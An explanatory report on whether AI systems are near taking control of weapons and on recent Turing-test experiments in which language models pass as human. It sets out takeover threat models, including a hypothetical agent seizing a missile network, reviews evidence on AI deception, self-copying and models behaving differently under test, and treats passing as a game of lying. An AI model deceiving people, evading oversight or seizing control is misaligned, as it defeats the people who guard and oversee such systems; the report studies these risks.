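# How close current AI systems are to taking over weapons, and how they fare on the Turing test

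## The two questions and the terms they use

People often argue that because artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot yet talk like human beings, they must be a very long way from commanding weapons. The usual measure of whether a machine can talk like a human is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The machine passes, roughly, if judges do no better than guessing.

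The argument claims that AI cannot pass as human in conversation and that AI is nowhere near taking control of nuclear or other weapons. It infers the second claim from the first, on the grounds that a machine that fails at small talk must be hopeless at something much harder. The two claims and the inference need separate examination, because either claim could be true without the other, and the inference could be bad even if both claims were true.

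AI systems have passed short text versions of the Turing test, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Passing the test does not show how close they are to taking over weapons. NATO's *Should artificial intelligence be banned from nuclear weapons systems* (2024) says that today's AI may pass the test but is not capable of independent thought.

The inference also depends on AI systems mastering easier tasks, such as chat, before harder ones, such as taking over weapons. Current systems don't develop in that order. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call these systems' abilities "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at a difficult task and fail at one that looks simpler. How well a system converses is therefore weak evidence of how well it can break into computers. Lying is a narrower link between the Turing test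 and taking over weapons. Cameron Jones, one of the researchers behind the experiment that UC San Diego describes, points out that the test is a game about lying for the models, and a takeover of weapons might well require lying to the people who guard them.

A related argument is based on the technology's general weaknesses. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025, cited slowing progress and a model that made up answers about 37% of the time. Such arguments go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues recorded continued gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation that same year.

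Some of the confusion is about what the term "AI" means. PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project* quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear-weapons expert, who complains that in the debate over AI and nuclear weapons "nobody really knows what AI is".

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that the model learns the statistical patterns of language well enough to predict the next word in a sequence. It contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, which is one reason developers cannot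 fully predict what a model will do.

This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers then refine the model by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps on harder problems.

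On its own, a language model turns text into more text. An agent is a language model given tools, such as a browser or a command line, and left to take many steps towards a goal. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website has gone down. The model writes a command to open the server's log, and surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model as more text. The model reads the error message and writes another command, and this repeats until the site works or the agent stops without succeeding.

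Agents matter more than chatbots for the question about weapons. A chatbot that can pass as human cannot act on a computer network unless someone connects it to one or it persuades a person to act for it.

Much of the software inside weapons does a narrow job, such as tracking aircraft and sorting friend from foe. It is neither a chatbot nor an agent, and it cannot hold a conversation. The phrase "AI in weapons" often refers to this narrower software, and we can learn little about it from progress in language models.

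### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do unasked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes much the same distinction. The word "tries" needs some care when applied to a machine. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and it separates having the capability from displaying it on a given occasion. For example, a chatbot that answers a judge's first question by announcing that it is an AI fails the Turing test, even if it might have passed with other instructions.

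Higher capability never hurts performance, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models this difference mathematically. In the standard model of test-taking, a system with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. For a propensity θ, the probability is the product of two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), rescaled to peak at 1. Success is then likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

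Their example is risk aversion. A system can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10. Both may be able to calculate the averages, so a capability score would miss the difference between them.

One model might know how to break into a military computer and never attempt it, while another might attempt it unprompted and fail. Bengio and colleagues add a third condition for AI systems to escape human control, which is an environment that gives the system the opportunity through access to networks, permission to act, and contact with something important. A person can also supply the motive. If an attacker orders an agent to break into a missile base, the agent's own propensities mainly affect whether it refuses.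 Its capability matters whether or not someone gave the order.

### Three meanings of a takeover

The phrase "AI taking over weapons" covers three different events.

Seizure, the kind of takeover familiar from films, means that an AI system gains control of weapons against the will of those who hold them. For example, an agent might enter a missile unit's network, lock out the officers and issue its own launch orders.

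Delegation means that a state deliberately gives software a part in selecting targets or using weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even though human operators were involved. The United States had chosen to let software help identify threats, and people died when the system made mistakes, but the software had not escaped human control as it might in a film.

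Influence means that people still make the decision, but a machine shapes what they believe when they make it. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, a test scenario showing a Soviet nuclear attack entered a missile warning system by mistake on 9 November 1979, and only a second check showed that the warning was false. No AI was involved, but the danger would have been the same if an AI system had produced the warning.

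Delegation and influence can be hard to tell apart in practice. Israel's Lavender system recommends targets and people approve them, which looks like influence, but Chatham House cites reports that operators lacked the time to verify the recommendations. Approving targets without time to verify them is close to delegation.

Confusing the three makes it hard even to state some experts' views. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand a nuclear launch to a machine, but that AI is already making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. These claims are consistent because the first is about delegation and the second is about influence. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) had argued years earlier that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without ever directly controlling a weapon.

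AI safety researchers use a similar division. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) separates active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, a system works around or against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until they can no longer oversee those decisions. Seizure is a form of active loss of control, while delegation and influence can both lead to passive loss of control.

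### What would count as close

"Close" to seizing weapons should mean that AI systems have carried out every necessary step, have combined those steps against real defences, and can do so reliably.

To take over weapons, an AI would have to get into a protected network, obtain or fake the authority of the people in charge, work for a long time without help, and make physical equipment respond. Success at one of these steps doesn't show that a system can do the others. Separate successes by different systems aren't enough either, because a single operation has to build on its own results and recover from its own mistakes. Bengio and colleagues make this point about loss of control in general, arguing that a system would need to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real-world settings.

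A cyber range is a simulated computer network built to test attack skills safely. It may have no one watching it, whereas a live military network has staff who can notice an intruder and disconnect a network cable.

Reliability matters because each additional step is another chance to fail. If a system succeeds at each step of a four-step operation 90% of the time, it completes the whole operation about 66% of the time. At 50% per step, it does so about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the system cannot retry. An agent that can retry unnoticed will do better, and one whose first error raises the alarm will do worse. The standard measures how close systems are to a dependable capability, and it should not be used to judge safety, because a system that usually fails could still be dangerous if someone can run it cheaply thousands of times.

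Delegation and influence have to be measured differently, because neither requires a machine to defeat anyone. A state can hand a decision to quite poor software. The relevant measures are what governments have built, what they permit, and how much time they give their own people to disagree with the software.

### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Researchers can answer the question about conversation by experiment. They recruit judges, run the test and publish the result, and others repeat it. Nobody outside a government can do the same with a launch system, because states keep such systems secret and a realistic trial would be gravely dangerous. Secrecy hides flaws as well as strengths, so it is no reason for alarm or comfort. Without public experiments, the evidence on weapons takeover is indirect, and it comes in four main kinds.

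Controlled tests, in which a researcher sets a task, fixes the conditions and counts successes, are the most precise. But Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that even a plain test score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement, because interpreting it requires assumptions about what being capable involves. The bigger problem for weapons is whether results carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties relevant to loss of control, such as deception and self-copying, in systems available up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on whether it would hold outside the laboratory. The reviewers suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties responsibly could, because a fully realistic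 experiment would create the hazard it was meant to study.

A test can make an agent look more dangerous than it is if the test network has weak defences, or safer than it is if the test fails to draw out the model's full ability. On the second problem, Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. This makes a success under fair conditions better evidence about an agent's ability than a failure.

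Incidents involve real networks and real victims, so they are realistic in a way that tests are not. But they are a haphazard sample. Nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unreported, and investigators often have to reconstruct how much of the work was done by the AI and how much by a person. Uuk and colleagues add that the most severe cases may be ones that nobody detects or can trace to an AI system. A short list of known incidents is therefore reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed any others.

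Developers' own reports often contain the earliest information about the strongest models, including models that the public cannot use. But a company reporting on its own products may have reasons to understate their dangers or overstate their power. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that outsiders see especially little of the systems that companies use only internally. A company's claims deserve more weight where an outside body has repeated the test, or where the company admits something embarrassing.

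Where nobody can run a test, we have to rely on expert judgement, but it rests on assumptions that readers often cannot check, and experts disagree widely. A RAND scenario study of May 2025, quoted by The Sociable, examined several ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons and found no plausible way for it to overcome existing constraints and cause human extinction. A researcher who co-wrote the study acknowledged in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that many AI researchers consider extinction plausible, though he finds pandemics and nuclear war the more tangible worry. The exact question put to experts matters, because an AI that could not cause extinction might still be able to seize a single missile battery, which would be far easier.

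## The short text test: how it is scored and who passes

People were claiming that machines had passed the Turing test before today's language models existed, and such claims are often based on different rules. The best evidence is for one version, a typed conversation lasting a few minutes. Several language models have now passed this version, but reliably only when told what kind of person to imitate.

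### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game between a man, a woman and a judge, with no machine involved. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and sends both of them typed questions. At the end, the judge must say which one is the man. The man tries to mislead the judge, while the woman tries to help. If asked about the length of his hair, the man can describe a woman's haircut. The woman can insist that she is the real woman, but the man can type the same thing.

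Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Would the judge "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman? By this criterion, the machine has to do as well as a human impostor, but it doesn't have to fool every judge.

Because the conversation is typed, the judge can't hear or see the respondent but can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions are requests for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His sample answers are far from superhuman. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, and after about 30 seconds gives the sum as 105,621, which is 100 too low.

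Later in the paper Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, treats the five minutes and the 70% as what Turing expected of machines around the year 2000, not as part of his criterion. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 1952 he was saying a machine would need at least another 100 years.

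The mix-up sets a low pass mark, because a judge who is right 70% of the time is fooled only 30% of the time. In 2014 the University of Reading used that 30% mark to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had modelled it on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its poor conversation. Temtsin and colleagues reject the announcement because it treats a forecast as a scoring rule.

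Most researchers skip the man–woman game and compare the machine's score with 50%, the score that guessing would produce. Temtsin and colleagues tested whether this shortcut is fair by running the original game 37 times. Judges identified the man in 16 games, or 43%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. At least in that sample, the 50% standard was about the same as the one set by a human impostor.

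### Two-party and three-party tests

In the two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing suggested a version of this in 1952, with a jury in place of the judge, but set no pass mark. The format is easy to run on a large scale. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, and in 60% of the games against a machine.

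Two-party scores are hard to interpret, however, because a system can pass and still be taken for a human less often than real people are. In a five-minute test from 2024, judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and the researchers counted this as a pass because it was no worse than the 50% expected by chance. The judges took real people for humans 67% of the time.

The three-party test avoids this problem. The judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and tries to pick out the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, argue that this is probably harder for the machine than a two-party test, partly because the judge can compare two live answers to the same question instead of comparing one answer with a mental picture of how people talk.

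The other reason is that the judge in a three-party test knows that exactly one of the two partners is human, so even the most trusting judge has to reject one of them. In a two-party test, a trusting judge may call everyone human and a suspicious one may call everyone a machine. Both habits change the machine's score for reasons unrelated to the machine.

The usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A win rate of 73% means judges found the real person in only 27% of games. Jones and Bergen argue that this score supports a stronger conclusion in a three-party test than in a two-party test, because a high two-party score shows that people easily mistake the machine for a human, while a three-party win rate of 50% means they cannot tell it from the human in the same game.

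### The Jones and Bergen experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person was due to play eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and sent the first message in each. After at most five minutes, the judge picked the human, rated their own confidence in the choice and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose a convenient definition of success afterwards.

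The main candidates were two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. Each took the test with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also contained the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen the two models and this character after trying seven models and five prompts.

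The researchers slowed the software's replies because instant ones would have given it away. An earlier version of the study, Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), gives the formula. Each reply was delayed by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character for typing it, about 0.03 seconds per character for reading the previous message, and a random pause for thought. A 40-character reply to a 50-character question would take about 14.5 seconds plus the random pause. The researchers also gave each model a name, a city and the local time so it could answer simple questions about where it was.

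Two weaker systems served for comparison. One was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given only the plain prompt. The other was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in a message and inserts keywords into ready-made replies.

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
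| LLaMA-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% |

The overall figures are as published, and recalculating them from the counts can shift them by a fraction of a point. With the persona prompt, both models passed in both groups, because judges did not identify the human significantly more often than chance. In both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people. The choice of pass mark makes a large difference. If 30% were enough, both models would also have passed overall with the plain prompt, and ELIZA would have come close among the online participants.

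GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games with online participants and 74 of 107 with students, for a total of 185 of 254, or 72.8%. A different sample of judges would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is √(0.728 × 0.272 / 254), or about 0.028. The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 67% to 78%, which is well above 50%. This calculation treats the games as independent, which is roughly right because each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 at most once, although the same person could be the human in several games.

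Students were harder to fool than the online participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on what they had in common, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

Judges might have run out of time in the five-minute games, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), LLaMA 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA 17% (16 of 95).

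Both language models passed again, but by smaller margins. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant. LLaMA's win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance in samples of this size. Judges still could not reliably identify the human with three times as long to talk, though the study doesn't show what would happen over several hours or with expert judges.

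### What a pass means

A machine passes if the experiment doesn't detect a difference between it and the humans. One reason a real difference can go undetected is that there were too few games. LLaMA passed with students after winning 49 of 108 games, or 45%. The 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so the result is consistent with judges guessing at random, but also with judges who can find the human 60% of the time. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness, because its whole interval is above 50%.

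A chatbot could also pass for a bad reason if the judges were careless. Judges who click at random will pick any machine as the human half the time, so every chatbot would pass. The experiment includes ELIZA to detect this. Random clicking would have given ELIZA about 50%, but it got 23%, so many of the judges must have been paying attention.

ELIZA's 23% gives a rough upper limit on how many judges were careless. If some judges clicked at random and the rest always spotted the machine, 46% must have clicked at random, since half of those would pick ELIZA. If the attentive judges could spot GPT-4.5 just as easily, it would also have scored 23%, but it scored 73%. Random clicking can't explain a score that high, because it only pulls scores towards 50%.

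This estimate is probably too harsh on the judges. Many picked ELIZA because it didn't behave like the AI systems they knew. One found it sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Something similar may explain how a machine can seem more human than a person. Judges can only compare each partner with their own expectations of people and of AI, and a program can fit those expectations better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine chosen as the human 73% of the time can still pass a test of indistinguishability, even though judges are clearly responding to some difference. They reason that two real people would also differ in how human they seem, and one of them might win most of the time. They add that the humans might have caught up if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

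The machine's text can also contain clues that judges miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right 78% of the time. The original human judges were right 55% of the time.

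Human judges' accuracy fell from 69% against models without a persona prompt to 40% against models with one. Claude's fell from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's hardly changed. GPTZero seems to detect statistical patterns in wording that a persona doesn't change, although it did poorly on ELIZA, which is not a language model. Hager and colleagues warn that the best software judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on text from those models.

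In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the clues are absent or people fail to use them. They collected written answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. Judges then saw one human and one machine answer to the same story and had to say which was which. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy.

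Human judges beat chance, but their score for picking out the human answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5, on a scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5 scored about 2.0 as the judge. The judges could not ask questions, so these results do not apply to live chat. Together with the reanalysis of the five-minute games, though, they suggest that people who fail to spot a machine are overlooking evidence available to them.

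### What the judges asked

Turing imagined judges who would set sums and chess problems. Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to sort the conversations by the kinds of question judges asked, and a game could fall into several categories. Small talk about jobs or daily activities appeared in 61% of games. In 50%, the judge asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Some judges asked whether the witness was human (19%) or tested its awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather (13%). Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning.

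Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may just have been better judges. The more popular questions were less useful, and asking about the weather or human experiences helped least. Models train on a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can describe such things without having felt them.

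When judges explained their choices, they most often cited the style of the language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Correct verdicts went with different reasons, such as how a witness handled questions (for instance, by always answering with another question) or a witness's lack of knowledge. One judge correctly chose the human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

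Ignorance is a useful clue because a language model has absorbed facts about nearly every subject, while most people can answer questions on only a few. A model that answers everything correctly is easy to identify, so to pass it has to withhold answers it could easily give. Turing described the reverse case, writing that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models in his experiment won by making the kinds of mistakes a human would make, not by displaying knowledge.

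A model can therefore fail the test because it knows too much or writes too well. GPT-4o did no better than a chatbot from the 1960s in this experiment, even though it is much better at programming and mathematics.

Judges who knew more about language models or frequently used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. Students were more likely than the online participants to ask logic and maths questions, but they also did better with nearly every other kind of question.

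### Earlier failures and a test in Finnish

Older models did much worse in three-party tests. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier experiments in which judges detected the machine more than 90% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues ran one of them at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In each of 37 games without a time limit, a judge talked to a person and to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4.5. All but one of the judges identified the machine. Games averaged about 14 minutes, and the researchers concluded that the usual five-minute limit discourages judges from looking closely enough.

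Time probably does not explain why their result differs so much from the later ones. In their data, game length did not predict whether the judge was right. They also recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for tests that compare a machine with guessing, which includes the fifteen minutes used by Jones and Bergen.

The model and its prompt are likelier explanations. The prompt gave GPT-4-Turbo the role of a student at the university, but it also required formal language, a limit of two sentences, and frequent "human-style" grammatical errors. That is an odd way for a student to chat, and it may have stood out beside a real student's replies. Both the model and the prompt changed between the two experiments, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The Canterbury result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo failed with that prompt, but weak evidence about later models.

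Nearly all the earlier passes came from English-speaking participants in the United States. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (September 2026), Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish with GPT-5.2 and 36 participants. Before the test, they registered a prediction that the model would fail, because models train on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language.

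Each judge wrote a question, rather than chatting live, and received one answer from another participant and one from the model. The judge picked the answer they thought was human, gave a reason, and repeated the process at least twice more before giving a final verdict. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed.

The sample of 36 games is small. Excluding undecided judges, 52% were right, with an approximate 95% interval of 34% to 69%, so judges who could identify the human two times out of three might still have produced this result. The games took 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each, so the conversations were shorter than those times suggest.

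Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges. They were right in only 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their 10-year-old selves. The human recommended starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model gave vaguer advice about not worrying what others think, but the judge judged it to be the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial word.

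The Finnish judges could tell people and machines apart to some extent, but many relied on a clue that no longer works. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. They also tended to do better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

### Does the persona prompt do the work?

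In the five-minute games, replacing the persona prompt with the plain one cut GPT-4.5's win rate from 73% to 36% and LLaMA's from 56% to 38%. Both models then scored below chance, significantly so with students but not with online participants. A natural objection is that the people who wrote the persona prompt passed the test, and that the models only followed their instructions.

Temtsin and colleagues had raised a version of this objection against the two-party test of 2024. The prompt in that test described a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously. They thought this character strongly resembled Eugene Goostman, and suggested that the prompt's "social engineering" might explain the pass, since a character is easier to play when judges expect little of it.

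In their 2025 version, Jones and Bergen called the question of whether the model or the prompt deserves the credit "a distinction without a difference". In their 2026 paper, they reply more fully that every AI system needs programming or instructions of some kind, including ELIZA, which depends on rules that a person wrote. Without a prompt, they argue, a language model would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and that it would be strange if this changed the verdict.

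This is a good reply if the question is what the models can do. The persona prompt gives the model a character and some background information, but the model still has to answer whatever a stranger decides to ask. Slang alone can't explain the wins either, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. The objection still has some merit, because judges relied heavily on style and the researchers had coached the models, but not the humans, in style.

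The reply is weaker if the question is what the models would do unaided. The plain prompt told them to pass as human, but they could not work out a convincing manner from it, and Jones and Bergen concede that this matters. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. This limitation does little to stop people who want to deceive others, since they can write a persona prompt themselves.

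The Finnish study suggests that the gap may be closing. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator, rather than writing a character themselves. It proposed an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details and avoids balanced, textbook-like arguments. The prompt also included advice to seem believable rather than intelligent or helpful.

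GPT-5.2 passed with this prompt, so the model had supplied most of the guidance that Jones and Bergen's models had needed from people. The researchers still had to ask for it, and they added one instruction of their own, to match the length of each human answer. This removed a clue that judges might otherwise have used.

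## Longer, expert, spoken and personal Turing tests

The tests that language models have passed were short, and the judges were mostly students and paid volunteers. A sceptic can reasonably ask for more time, better judges, spoken conversation, or a harder role than a generic stranger. Researchers have tried several of these changes, with much more mixed results. The most demanding version comes from a 2002 bet, and probably nobody has run it yet.

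### The Kurzweil and Kapor wager

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting human-level AI, bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit, administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity the winner chooses. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules.

A committee of three people picks three judges and three humans whom the judges don't know. The three humans and the computer are the candidates. Each judge interviews each candidate by text message for two hours, which adds up to eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. The candidates may all invent their life stories. A full session has at least three trials.

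The computer must meet two conditions. After the interviews, each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median, or middle, rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three humans. For example, a computer ranked 2, 3 and 4 has a median of 3, so it meets this second condition if the humans' medians are 4, 2 and 1.

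If the computer fools each judge with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of meeting the first condition is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term is the chance that it fools all three judges. The second is the chance that it fools exactly two, since any one of the three can be the judge who isn't fooled. The total is 50% at p = 0.5 and 82% at p = 0.73, which was GPT-4.5's win rate in the five-minute games.

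A win rate and p measure different things, so GPT-4.5 would not necessarily have had an 82% chance. An indistinguishable machine would win half of its three-party games. In the wager, though, the judge gives a verdict on each of four candidates. A judge who knows that only one is a computer, but has no idea which, will name a human as the computer 75% of the time. For an indistinguishable machine, p would then be 0.75, and it would fool at least two judges 84% of the time. The same machine would have only a somewhat better than even chance of meeting the stricter ranking condition.

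Other differences make the wager harder for the machine. It has far more chances to slip up in two hours than in five minutes, and the committee can choose experts as judges. The three judges' verdicts are also unlikely to be independent, because they all talk to the same computer and a single flaw, such as forgetting what it said an hour earlier, could expose it to all of them. If the judges always agreed, the chance of fooling at least two would be p, or 73% in this example.

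The rules don't say how to combine the trials, which also matters. A computer with an 82% chance of meeting the first condition in each trial would meet it in at least two of three trials about 92% of the time, but in all three only 55% of the time.

### Whether anyone has run it, and what forecasters expect

Any committee member can call a session before 2029 but must pay for it. The bet was still unsettled in late 2025. Barnett (2020) asks in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question on the forecast-pooling website Metaculus, whether a computer will win the bet for Kurzweil. That question was open on 30 October 2025. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money betting market that lists the wager's rules as one possible standard, seems to have been open on 9 May 2026. An open question means that no computer had officially passed by that date, though one could have tried and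 failed. The most likely explanation is that nobody has held a session.

On 30 October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's question gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. Two play-money markets on the same bet stood lower, at 52% and 55%, on 24 November 2025.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) uses a similarly strict standard. On 17 October 2025, its 175 forecasters had a median estimate of 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. In February 2025, the median had been 4 December 2028. It moved five months later during a year in which language models passed the short test, so forecasters don't seem to have taken that result as a sign that AI would pass the long test sooner. These estimates are about a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since.

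### Does more time help the judge?

Research only partly supports the obvious argument for a two-hour test, that judges should do better with more evidence. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell human group discussions from ones generated by the language models GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B. Their accuracy rose as discussions grew to eight posts but was close to guessing at sixteen, and length had no statistically significant effect overall. Hager and colleagues also found no simple relationship between length and accuracy when software judged transcripts of the five-minute games. In both studies, though, the judges could only read what others had written, whereas an interviewer can use extra time to follow up on a suspicious answer.

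Some evidence about live questioning comes from tests in which both the judge and the imitator are language models. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human with any "agent", meaning anything that exchanges messages, with or without tools. The judge, B, talks to a hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is a different system, A, instructed to imitate B. A passes if B identifies its partner correctly with a probability of no more than ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance above guessing.

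The researchers ran 2,160 of these games with nine language models. For five pairs, they also varied the number of turns from one to eight. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. When the judge was Ministral 8B, a much smaller model from the French company Mistral, Gemini fooled it nearly every time, regardless of the number of turns.

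More time seems to help judges who know what to ask. If this is also true of people, extending a test from fifteen minutes to two hours could make it much harder with expert judges but might make little difference with ordinary ones. The wager's rules let the committee choose between expert and ordinary judges.

### Several people and machines in one conversation

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which every participant is also a judge, whereas in Turing's game one judge questions the others. The software put participants into chat rooms of four without telling anyone how many of the others were human. After three minutes of free conversation, everyone, including the machines, had to name the humans in the room. Seventeen people took part, along with 19 artificial participants based on four language models.

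The human participants' accuracy was 72%, against 47% for the machines. It is hard to say how far the human figure is above guessing, because the paper describes accuracy in two ways. It counts an answer as correct only if it names all of the humans and none of the machines, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. But it also describes accuracy as how well people labelled individual participants, and guessing would then score 50%. Either way, people were right only half the time when they named someone as human, and they missed about a third of the real humans.

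The machines were recognizable mostly because they wrote too much. Humans averaged 5.3 words per message. The machines' messages were more than three times as long, and each machine sent about 3.5 times as many messages. Humans also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the machines.

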